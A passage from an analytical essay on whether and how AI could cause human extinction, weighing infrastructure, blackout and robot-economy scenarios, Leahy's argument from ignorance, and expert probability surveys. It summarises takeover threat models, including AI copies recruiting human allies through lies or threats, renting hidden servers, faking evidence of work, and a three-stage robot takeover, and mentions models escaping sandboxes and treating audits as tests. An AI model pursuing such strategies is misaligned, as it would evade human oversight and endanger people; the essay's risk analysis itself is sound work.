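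That reply is reasonable, but it removes only some of RAND's obstacles. An AI in control of the world would no longer have to hide, and it could search for the last survivors for centuries. It would still have to want them dead or be indifferent to their survival, and it would need a way to maintain its machines without people. The bombing of Rotterdam is evidence about how people lose control, but not about either of those conditions.

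### When machines need the land

Vermeer writes that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. This is true of launching missiles or secretly stockpiling gas, but machines could also cause extinction without anyone intending it, by taking over the land people live on.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans. It sorts such events by who intended the killing: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. Each category has an invented story meant to show how it could happen, with no probability given. Because the definition includes killing almost all humans, some of the stories might leave enough survivors for humanity to recover.

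The story in which nobody means to kill anyone involves infrastructure most directly. Robots take over nearly all paid work, win legal rights, and soon become the main producers and customers. People become a small minority of consumers and voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and equipment for machines pays better than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines builds up in some places. The machines kill the people who protest violently, and most of the rest starve within a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

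In this scenario, the power stations keep working but no longer serve people. This also partly answers the point about subsistence farmers, who can live without a grid but still need land. The scenario's weakness is political, because people today have armies, votes and legal title to the land, and they would have to lose all of these before farming ended. Critch and Tsimerman have this happen within a few years of 2030, which seems very fast for a change that must reach every country on Earth.

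Two of the other stories depend on machines that can supply themselves. In the story about states, robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, so countries trade less and have less to lose from a war. They give drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation, one border violation sets off another, and the drones keep fighting while the countries' populations die. In the story about companies, robotics firms own enough mines and factories to build robots without outside suppliers. Several end up at war with their own governments, and one releases a pathogen. In both stories, self-sufficient infrastructure makes the conflict possible, but the deaths are caused directly by weapons.

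AISafety.info makes much the same argument as MIRI about a superintelligence whose industry ruins the conditions people need to live, and applies it to isolated survivors. People on a remote island might survive the takeover but die much later because the island had become too hot. The page says this could be avoided if nobody builds such a system, if someone aligns it or stops it partway, or if it cares about people even a little.

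| Route | What has to keep working for the AI | How it reaches isolated survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Long worldwide blackout | Its own power supply | It doesn't |
| Nuclear war | Access to the weapons, or influence over the people who command them | Fallout and cold, probably not enough |
| Engineered diseases | Laboratories, then drones or human helpers | Follow-up attacks |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | Chemical plants and storage, in secret | Heat everywhere |
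| Machine economy | Nearly all of industry, without people | Loss of farmland, pollution, waste heat |

The methods that could plausibly kill everyone are also those that require the AI to have the most working industry. This is a serious difficulty if that industry needs people to run it.

### Whether the AI would outlive its maintenance crews

At present, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. The research group AI Impacts raises this objection in a post titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). The group argues that making the other side lose a conflict does not guarantee winning it, because both sides can lose.

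Data centers take electricity from a grid that people operate, and people make and install replacements when any of its many parts break. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and producing new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Only a few companies can do each step, and they are spread across several countries. Much of what their engineers know has never been written down, so new engineers learn it by working beside experienced ones, and other companies have struggled to copy it.

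A commenter complained that the post ignores obvious ways an AI could reduce these problems, which seems right about the chips. An AI that killed everyone would have all the world's chips. If it needed 100,000 at a time and 10 million still worked, it would have a hundred full sets, enough for 600 years if each set lasted six years. These numbers are invented, and stored chips would deteriorate, but a lack of chip factories seems unlikely to stop the AI in its first decade.

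The AI would need repairs much sooner. A cooling pump can fail in the first week, and a person or robot would have to install a replacement. The objection is strongest against an AI that has no robots able to do ordinary maintenance. To keep one data center running, an AI might need only a solar farm, a warehouse of spare parts and a few hundred good robots, but to expand its industry across the planet, it would have to learn to make everything, including chips.

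The most common reply is that the AI would wait. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of deliberate killing by AI, two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, then win a war with the help of human allies. The systems keep the survivors comfortable while building an economy that runs entirely on robots. Once that economy no longer needs people, the systems turn all living things, including the remaining humans, into fuel and building material.

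AI Impacts answers that waiting is risky too. The AI could not be confident that it could run a chip factory or a grid until it had tried, and people would notice it making semiconductors much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. This is a good answer if the AI has to build the factories in secret, but a poor one if companies build them openly to save on wages. Nobody would raise an alarm about a robot-run power station that its owner had ordered and paid for, and running it would give the AI the practice it needed.

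Another reply is that the AI could spare the people it needs. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard, because the AI would have to win over or coerce the relevant workers all over the world rather than a small group it had picked. But the AI would not need to tell them its plans. Most people who maintain transformers do so for a salary and don't ask what the electricity is for. This reply helps explain how an AI could take over while still depending on people, but it also means that humans would not go extinct for as long as the AI needed those workers. The workers would themselves need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the AI might have to keep millions of people alive.

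The AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI with long-term goals has a reason to survive, and that an AI without them has much less reason to kill everyone. It acknowledges that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI doing the same would still be a danger. People who used an AI as a weapon might not care whether the AI survived either, but people rarely aim for complete extinction. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas, wanted to kill everyone except several thousand of its own members, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh.

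RAND's fourth requirement would apply even to an AI that was indifferent to its own survival. If the AI shut down every power station, including the ones it ran on, it would stop working while the subsistence farmers were still alive. To kill them too, it would need a weapon that kept working without it, such as a gas that stays in the atmosphere for centuries, or perhaps a living organism. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research on "mirror bacteria", which would have the opposite molecular handedness to all known life. They feared that such bacteria could evade immune systems and spread through people, animals and plants.

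### Hundreds of millions of minds and not enough hands

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could overpower humanity without being much smarter than we are. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

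To avoid being unplugged, the AI copies would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit people through lies, threats, money or sincere promises of good treatment later. These allies would rent buildings and servers in their own names, so the authorities would see an ordinary business. Alternatively, the AIs could stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were working for it. Once they had enough robots, weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions have them too and still surprise governments.

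This is a strong argument that numbers matter as well as intelligence, but it covers only the number of minds, and running infrastructure also takes physical work. A hundred million copies in a data center can design a better pump but can't install it, and they all stop if the cooling fails. Until robots are good enough to do this work, the copies depend on people, and more copies need more electricity, buildings and repairs. Karnofsky also defines defeat broadly: people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Only the first is extinction, and because the AIs in his scenarios have human allies, they have a reason to prefer one of the others, at least for a while.

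A post on the LessWrong forum, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, describes a three-stage plan, centered on robots, by which an AI could kill everyone without vast intelligence or microscopic self-copying machines. First, the AI takes over one country, ruling through human puppets. It then uses that country to build robots that build more robots, partly underground. Finally, it attacks everyone else with diseases, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

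The post acknowledges that the middle stage would be difficult. Chip factories would be the main obstacle, and the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy. Other countries might notice and bomb it before it was finished. The post guesses, without giving a calculation, that construction would take about a year, but a single chip factory usually takes several years to build today. The post is most useful for separating the possible outcomes. An AI could kill everybody and itself, or rule over people, without robots. It would need an industry independent of humans only if it wanted to survive without people.

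Nothing publicly known in 2026 comes close to such an industry, though parts of it exist. Factories around the world had about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most repeat a few movements in a fixed place. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since 2001, in a factory that can run for weeks with nobody inside. That factory still depends on parts, electricity and repairs from elsewhere. Chip factories are among the most automated workplaces in the world, with machines carrying silicon wafers from step to step, yet TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people.

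Amazon's million warehouse robots and Aurora's driverless trucks show how quickly companies will automate a task once it is profitable. But Aurora's trucks, which can drive themselves from Dallas to Houston, cannot change their own tires. To keep an AI running without people, robots would have to handle the irregular jobs that remain after routine ones are automated, such as removing a corroded bolt, pumping out a flooded basement or replacing a part that no longer fits. They would also have to repair one another. The self-defeat objection depends on the limits of present robots, and nobody knows how long those limits will last. Robots may improve quickly if AI systems take over much of the research.

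### Disempowerment without deaths

An AI that needs people has a reason not to kill them all, but it may have no reason to obey them. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, by a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, warns that humanity could be "completely disempowered and go extinct", either suddenly or slowly. Disempowerment and extinction often appear together like this, but disempowerment requires much less to go wrong. None of the obstacles in RAND's study applies to it. The AI would not have to find remote villages, make a new disease or hide a huge quantity of gas, and it could leave the power stations to the people who run them now.

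While people can still correct or stop an AI, it has to defeat them before it can kill them all. Once people are disempowered, their survival depends on the AI's goals and on whether it still needs their work. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people living under the two AI systems have pleasant, entertaining lives, and many fall in love with AIs whose job is to keep them calm. They don't notice that robots are replacing them in the economy, because nobody has the power to investigate such things any longer. An AI that cared about people a little might leave them in that condition forever.

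## What follows from how little is known about AI

Nobody can tell in advance whether a superintelligence would kill people, rule them or leave them alone. Connor Leahy thinks this ignorance is reason enough not to build one. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* describes him as a German-American AI researcher who co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer community that built the first open-source large language models. He then co-founded Conjecture, which he ran until 2026, and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

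Leahy, Alfour and colleagues set out the argument in *The Compendium*, a 2024 introduction to extinction risk for non-technical readers. Leahy has repeated and extended it in interviews. He mentions infrastructure only in passing, as when he told Clearer Thinking in 2023 that AI systems might "hack all the computers, take control of the infrastructure, or whatever".

### Programs that nobody wrote

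Leahy starts with how developers make AI systems, which he describes as "more like grown rather than written" in Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, a podcast from the summer of 2026. Programmers write a pump controller's software line by line, so if the pump starts at the wrong moment, somebody can look for the line responsible. To make a neural network, developers choose a general structure and a huge amount of data, and an automatic training process adjusts billions of numbers until the network does its task well. Leahy recalls how much it shocked him that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned what a dog or a poem was from a mass of books, web pages and junk, without anyone telling it.

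A developer cannot look up the reason for a model's answer in those numbers. Asking the model isn't reliable either. Leahy says it will give a plausible reason, but if the user deletes that reason and asks again, it may give a completely different one. An operator who asked the town's software why it had raised the chlorine dose would get an explanation that might be unrelated to the actual cause.

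In *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, a November 2024 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, Leahy compares the complexity of ordinary software with that of neural networks. He retells an engineer's account of working on the Oracle database, a program of some 20 million lines. Changing a few lines meant running millions of tests for days, then fixing the thousands that failed. Ordinary software tends to stop improving at about this stage because its maintainers can no longer keep track of it. A neural network can keep improving with more data and computing power, whether or not anyone understands the result, so its developers can make it far more powerful than anything they could write by hand.

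### What a theory of intelligence would provide

Leahy and colleagues also argue that humanity has no formal theory of intelligence. Leahy says such a theory might provide, for example, a proof of the minimum intelligence a program needs to drive a car. He compares this with a result about sorting. Five items can be arranged in 120 orders. Each comparison of two items has two possible results, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁶, or 64, orders. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs therefore needs at least seven comparisons for some lists of five items.

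No theorem about AI proves, for example, that models below a certain size could not take over a power grid. If one did, utilities could use those models without having to trust them.

AI companies do have scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text, and the data and computing used to train it. Leahy calls this "alchemy". A company can predict a model's loss without knowing whether the model will be able to drive a car, just as an alchemist might have a working recipe for sulfur without understanding chemistry.

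He goes too far when he adds that people can predict basically nothing else. For example, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete has risen fairly steadily, although the UK's AI Security Institute soon had to revise its estimate of the pace. Forecasts based on such trends are useful, but they don't set a firm upper limit on what the next model will be able to do.

### Why tests cannot prove safety

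This ignorance does rule out confidence that a superintelligence would be safe. Suppose a utility tests an AI on *n* simulated emergencies and it handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an AI handles *n* simulated emergencies without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 3,000 clean tests, a utility still could not rule out a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an AI giving a million commands a day would fail almost a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that real emergencies resemble the simulated ones and that the AI behaves the same way in both.

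Engineers with a good theory can predict results they haven't tested. They can calculate that a pipe will withstand a certain pressure before anyone has tried it, because they understand how steel behaves. Nobody can yet make this kind of prediction about a neural network in a situation it has never faced, such as controlling a whole region's water supply for the first time.

Leahy gives a recent example of people drawing the wrong conclusion from ignorance. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model in 2026, the stated reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its developer has forbidden. By his account, a group of technologists objected in an open letter that every model has jailbreaks and nobody knows how to get rid of them. He replies that this makes the product more dangerous. He is right that a fault isn't acceptable just because nobody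 can fix it. But the technologists could still have been right that singling out one company was unfair, and how much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do once jailbroken.

### From ignorance to a probability

None of this shows that disaster is likely. If a worker finds an unlabeled drum in the waterworks' chemical store, nobody should pour it into the town's water, but the missing label doesn't make it probable that the drum contains poison. How probable that is depends on what else the waterworks keeps there.

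Counting the possible outcomes does not produce a probability either. Someone who lists two outcomes, extinction and survival, and treats them as equally likely gets a 50 percent risk of extinction. If they split survival into recovery after mass death, lasting disempowerment and no catastrophe, the same method gives 25 percent, although they have learned nothing new about AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI company, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A number used that way is a poor basis for comparing AI with dangers whose frequency people have measured.

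To conclude from our ignorance about AI that extinction is highly probable, Leahy also needs a premise about what AI would want and what it could do. He gives one on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), where he says he expects that a more intelligent species would win if it wanted our resources.

The first of this premise's two claims is that a superintelligence would want resources that people need. This is essentially MIRI's argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources. Ignorance gives the claim some support, because developers who cannot choose a system's goals precisely have to accept whatever goals training produces. For extinction to be likely, most of those goals would also have to be incompatible with human survival. That might be true, but training doesn't select goals at random. Anthropic's newer models leave their sandbox far less often than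 an older one did, at least in tests they may have recognized as tests. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but it shows that developers can influence behavior they don't fully understand.

Contrary to the second claim, greater intelligence may not be enough for an AI to win a conflict with humans. An AI smarter than every engineer would still need robots or people to replace a failed cooling pump, so the outcome also depends on who controls the equipment when the conflict starts.

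### Using what nobody understands

People already rely on many things they cannot explain. Leahy's 2026 interviewer brought up anesthesia, and Leahy agreed that nobody understands exactly what it switches off. Doctors have used it since the 1840s, and it is now very safe because they learned from what happened to a great many patients, some of whom died. The example supports LeCun's view that engineers can make AI safe by finding and correcting faults, as long as the early failures are survivable.

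Like AI systems, dogs are grown rather than written, and owners train them without reading their brains. Leahy replies that feedback also teaches dogs to deceive. For example, a dog that has already had breakfast may beg a second person for another one. He accepts that such training is good enough for a dog, and for a chatbot that says the right thing most of the time. But he argues that a superintelligence would have to be vastly more reliable because it could do so much more harm.

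His case for waiting does not depend on a high probability of disaster. Let *p* be the probability that building superintelligence now would kill everyone, *L* the number of lives this would cost, and *D* the number of lives lost by waiting, for example because new medicines arrive later. If waiting would remove the danger, it saves lives on average whenever

p × L > D.

Suppose waiting would lead to 10 million deaths but remove a probability *p* that all 8 billion people die. Waiting then results in fewer expected deaths if *p* is above 1 in 800. These figures are invented and leave out future generations. Counting those generations would lower the threshold much further.

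The threshold also depends on how long people would have to wait. In 2023 Leahy guessed that the world's best physicists could work out neural networks in about ten years. By 2026 he was suggesting that three generations of the greatest mathematicians, scientists and philosophers could "maybe" learn how to control superintelligence. The second problem is harder, so he hasn't necessarily changed his mind. But if the wait were eighty years instead of ten, and the losses from waiting grew in proportion, the threshold in the example would rise to 1 in 100. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 300 would accept a ten-year delay but reject an eighty-year one.

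### What researchers can now read inside a model

Leahy said in 2023 that people had "basically no idea" how neural networks work. In 2026 he cited a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3 percent of what goes on inside these networks, though it is hard to know what that percentage is measured against.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has advanced since Leahy's first remark. Anthropic can detect some of what a model is taking into account while it works, which is how the company found signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating many audit scenarios as tests.

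Such readings can be useful even without a complete theory. At the waterworks, a monitor based on them might detect that the software was about to record the chlorine dose it had planned to give instead of the dose it gave. But even a good monitor could miss some deceptions, and its developers could measure how often it did only on deceptions they had found some other way.

Leahy wants much more than a monitor. At Conjecture he proposed systems that would show the facts and steps behind every result, so that a person could check any step. He compares this with his own computer, which he doesn't fully understand, though for each part some engineer could explain it. Reading a network's internal activity falls short of this because the reading may itself be wrong. So "basically no idea" is now too pessimistic, but his main point, that nobody can guarantee what a model will do, still holds.

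### Unprecedented systems and unprecedented harm

The philosopher Adam Bales makes a more careful argument from uncertainty in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). He argues that several harms from AI could make one another worse until they caused a catastrophe. He claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely. He compares this to NASA planning a space mission, when engineers study possible failures without first proving that any will happen.

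The harms he describes include cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, accidents in AI-run infrastructure that cause blackouts, disinformation, unemployment and growing inequality. They would interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. For example, COVID-19 at its worst left Britain's health system with little spare capacity. Rich people might not press for repairs if they could pay for private hospitals. After a series of disasters, people may also stop trying.

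This affects whether a region could restore its power in time. Repair crews who could deal with one attack might fail if a second emergency had already taken half of them away, or if false reports kept sending them to the wrong substations. Bales also points out that an AI trying to take over a society already in this condition would need less ability and run less risk.

Bales comes closest to Leahy's argument when he imagines AI systems making most of society's important decisions. People have some idea of what human-run societies do, he writes, but an AI-driven one would have no precedent, so we should be more open to the possibility that it will cause unprecedented harm. This is a sound reason to reject a probability of zero, but by the same reasoning we should also be more open to unprecedented benefits. Bales says he sets the benefits aside to study how things could go wrong. That is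 a reasonable way to find dangers, but it means his paper cannot show how likely they are.

He is also concerned with a broader catastrophe than mass death, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes a permanent dictatorship or a world in which AI systems make the decisions and most people live barely tolerable lives. Two of his three routes lead mainly to such outcomes, and only the third, an AI takeover, explicitly includes extinction. His argument therefore supports concern about disempowerment more than the claim that failing infrastructure would kill everyone.

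### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years training AI models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within two days the post had more than 150 million views.

Other insiders agreed in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals people intend. He put the risk above 10 percent within a decade and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that senior employees were generally the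 most worried.

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's post, was more precise. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment. He says "most people could die" if that happens, but doesn't mention extinction. News coverage mostly treated all these statements as the same warning.

Critics suspected the warnings were a sales pitch, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But that explains Coxon's own behavior poorly, because he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. Axios calls the warnings vague and impossible to check but considers it reckless to ignore people who can see unreleased models. Their access is a good reason to listen to them about what AI can do. It doesn't give them special knowledge of how long a city can survive without water, so they could be well informed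 about the models and still be wrong about how many people would die.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a Fortune commentary, complains that Coxon failed to answer the question she considers most essential, which is what people are supposed to do about the threat rather than how they would die. She notes that he named no project that anyone could stop, proposed no law and gave no example of managers ignoring a warning. The journalist Ian Krietzberg likewise observed that Coxon revealed nothing secret about either company.

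Those are fair complaints to make about a whistleblower, but Coxon was mainly urging other researchers to demand different conditions. Forlini also credits him with making it easier for them to speak up. Other critics focused on the post's failure to explain how an AI would kill anyone, which even an excellent list of proposed laws might not have fixed.

### Whether warners must say how people would die

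Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, advises readers to ask "how" whenever somebody predicts extinction. He says people who make such predictions never have specifics and fall back on the claim that a sufficiently powerful AI will "figure it out", which he calls magic. He also complains that nobody will rule out destruction completely, so tiny probabilities sound like serious ones.

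"Never" is wrong, because MIRI has described several ways a superintelligence might kill everyone, and Critch and Tsimerman have written whole stories about it. Skeptics have worked on the details too. One of RAND's researchers wrote in Scientific American that the team doubted percentages were much use to policymakers, but the team found one method it thought would work if an AI carried it out. Hamiel quotes the team's statement that it could not rule out extinction, but he doesn't mention that method. His criticism is much fairer when applied to Coxon's post.

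Leahy dislikes describing scenarios, which he says leads to "futurist whack-a-mole". He offers one, a critic finds a detail that doesn't work, and people then dismiss the whole danger. Probability theory partly supports him. If there were ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰,

or about 18 percent. Proving one route impossible would lower it only to about 17 percent. But the routes are rarely independent. If every scenario that experts examine fails for the same reason, such as an AI's need for human repair crews, the unexamined ones become less believable as well.

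He also compares the situation to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players in history. He cannot predict Carlsen's moves, but he knows that Carlsen would win.

This works in chess because players have ratings based on many past games. If two players' ratings differ by *d* points, the weaker one's expected share of the points is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A chess player rated 1,200 points below Magnus Carlsen should score about one point in a thousand games. There is no such rating for how well an AI can keep a continent's grid shut down while people try to restart it. Chess players also begin with equal pieces, and a decent club player has a real chance against a grandmaster who starts without a queen. People would begin a contest over infrastructure with control of nearly all the pump houses, breakers and spare parts, unless they had already handed most of that control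 to AI.

The chess comparison is also a weak argument about infrastructure, because if nobody can predict a superintelligence's moves, nobody can predict that it will cut off the water. Anyone who claims that an AI would use infrastructure as the weapon has to defend the details, including how the AI would power its own computers and how people who never had a power grid would die.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks for these details in the terms that risk analysts use:

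risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Hazard is the probability of a harmful event, exposure is what could be lost, and vulnerability is how badly the event would affect it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a three-month blackout in a region of 50 million people, and that the blackout would kill one in a thousand of them, approximately the rate in Puerto Rico. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 50,000,000 × 0.001, or 500. Someone who knows nothing about AI can estimate the population and the death rate. AI mainly affects the probability of a blackout, but it also affects the death rate if it prevents repairs.

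Benthall argues that in many extinction stories the direct hazard is a virus or a nuclear weapon, and AI only makes it cheaper or more likely. If so, he thinks people should worry at least as much about public health and disarmament as about AI. For infrastructure, the equivalent would be hand switches, spare transformers and trained crews. These would help against hackers, storms and arsonists as well as AI, and buying them doesn't require knowing how neural networks work.

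But his formula suits storms better than intelligent attackers. An attacker can look for the town whose manual switch has rusted, while a hurricane strikes towns regardless of how well they are run. The probability of an attack therefore depends on the vulnerability, and analysts who estimate the two separately may underestimate the risk. AI could also increase many hazards at once, which is a good reason to regulate AI as well as viruses and power stations.

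Leahy expects the last stage to be "mostly very confusing". Markets and politics would behave oddly, new technologies would appear with no clear origin, and people would not agree on what was happening until it was too late. That could easily be true of a slow loss of influence. The prediction is less convincing for a blackout, because everyone notices one and crews can start work before they know the cause. Operators in Spain and Portugal had their grids running again within a day, long before investigators finished explaining the collapse.

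Expert reviews give little more detail than Coxon did. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, found that researchers had described the pathways to such a catastrophe only in general terms. According to Axios, the 2026 edition judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that an AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

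It is reasonable to ask people who warn of extinction to list what an AI would have to do to cause it. A chess player cannot predict how Magnus Carlsen will win, but knows that he has to trap the king and can watch the squares around it. Similarly, an AI trying to cause a long blackout would have to control many sites, keep repair crews from running them by hand and keep its own computers powered, whatever its plan. A utility can check today how many of its sites one AI system could reach, and how many of those its crews could still run without that system.

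## How likely the outcome is and how soon it could come

Most published estimates cover AI catastrophe from any cause, and only one of the main surveys singles out infrastructure as a likely cause. The estimates also concern different harms over different periods, although people quote them side by side.

### What the surveys counted

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts on AI and other dangers or superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political events over shorter periods. The organizers asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of the world's people died within five years, and extinction meant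 that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at about 2 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 12 percent. For extinction, the figures were about 0.4 and 3 percent. The participants debated in teams and could win prizes for accuracy, but neither group persuaded the other.

Dividing the second pair of figures by the first gives a rough value for 1 − Q, the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. It is just under a fifth for the superforecasters and a quarter for the experts. Both seem far too high for a catastrophe caused only by a blackout, which would leave many subsistence farmers alive. But the participants were considering every kind of AI catastrophe, including engineered diseases. The tournament also counted some outcomes with a few thousand survivors as extinction, though that might be enough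 people to repopulate the planet.

The largest survey of AI researchers grouped human extinction with permanent disempowerment. It was conducted in the fall of 2023 with 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Each received one of three similar questions, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The most general asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expected AI to rule forever over a healthy human population could therefore give the same answer as one who expected everybody to die. Among the 1,321 people who answered that version, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher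 because a minority gave very large numbers.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Another group answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the question about AI advances of any kind, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one.

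Estimates depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports that the audience at a public Harvard event, asked nearly the same question before it began, gave a median answer between 40 and 60 percent. Even experts' answers range from almost zero, given by Yann LeCun, to 99 percent, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. They may be underestimating the danger because they haven't studied it. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, so the link between knowledge and worry doesn't show which side is right.

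### A million deaths or $100 billion

Some of the highest recent survey figures come from a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Before each new round, the specialists saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the following five years.

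If companies and governments take no new precautions, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17 percent for misaligned AI. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figures were 12, 12 and 9 percent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition between AI developers tied for the highest average severity. Misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, did not rank in the top five.

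"Catastrophic" in this study means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, far below the tournament's threshold of one in ten.

The study gives no probability for infrastructure damage because it treats that as one of the ten kinds of harm on its scale, not as one of its 24 risks. The closest risk, weapons and cyberattacks, also includes bioweapons and autonomous weapons. The 24 figures can't be added together because one event could count under several risks, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts, and that specialists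 tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

### A newer panel that names infrastructure

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Both groups gave a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035.

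The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. This is good evidence that informed people expect AI to cause trouble at utilities. But Texas had nearly five times the threshold of 50 deaths in 2021, and AI did not cause them.

The panel was far less worried about mass death. The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within a five-year period, with separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical work by then. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The chances by 2030 were 0.08 percent and 1 percent, respectively.

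Some of the forecasters thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. LeCun hopes so too, but this can happen only if the smaller disasters come first.

### Hinton, Amodei and Hubinger

Individuals' estimates are often less precise than the surveys, and people who repeat them tend to change their meaning. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, said in 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. Lists of these estimates sometimes give his figure as 50 percent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* traces that number to his answer to a different question. An interviewer asked whether he was optimistic that people could find a good way forward, and Hinton said he was "kind of 50-50 on that".

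Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. His estimate includes people misusing AI and AI provoking conflict between countries, and he did not say that everyone would die.

In a 2023 post, Paul Christiano gave a 20 percent probability that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. He gave 46 percent for humanity having irreversibly ruined its future by then, which includes outcomes in which nobody dies. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* lists the 20 percent figure as his probability of extinction, even though it also covers outcomes with survivors.

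Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (September 9, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, even if progress was rapid. Hubinger can see unreleased models, while superforecasters have a better record of prediction, though only on questions resolved within a few years. Neither Hubinger nor the superforecasters have a record of predicting extinction.

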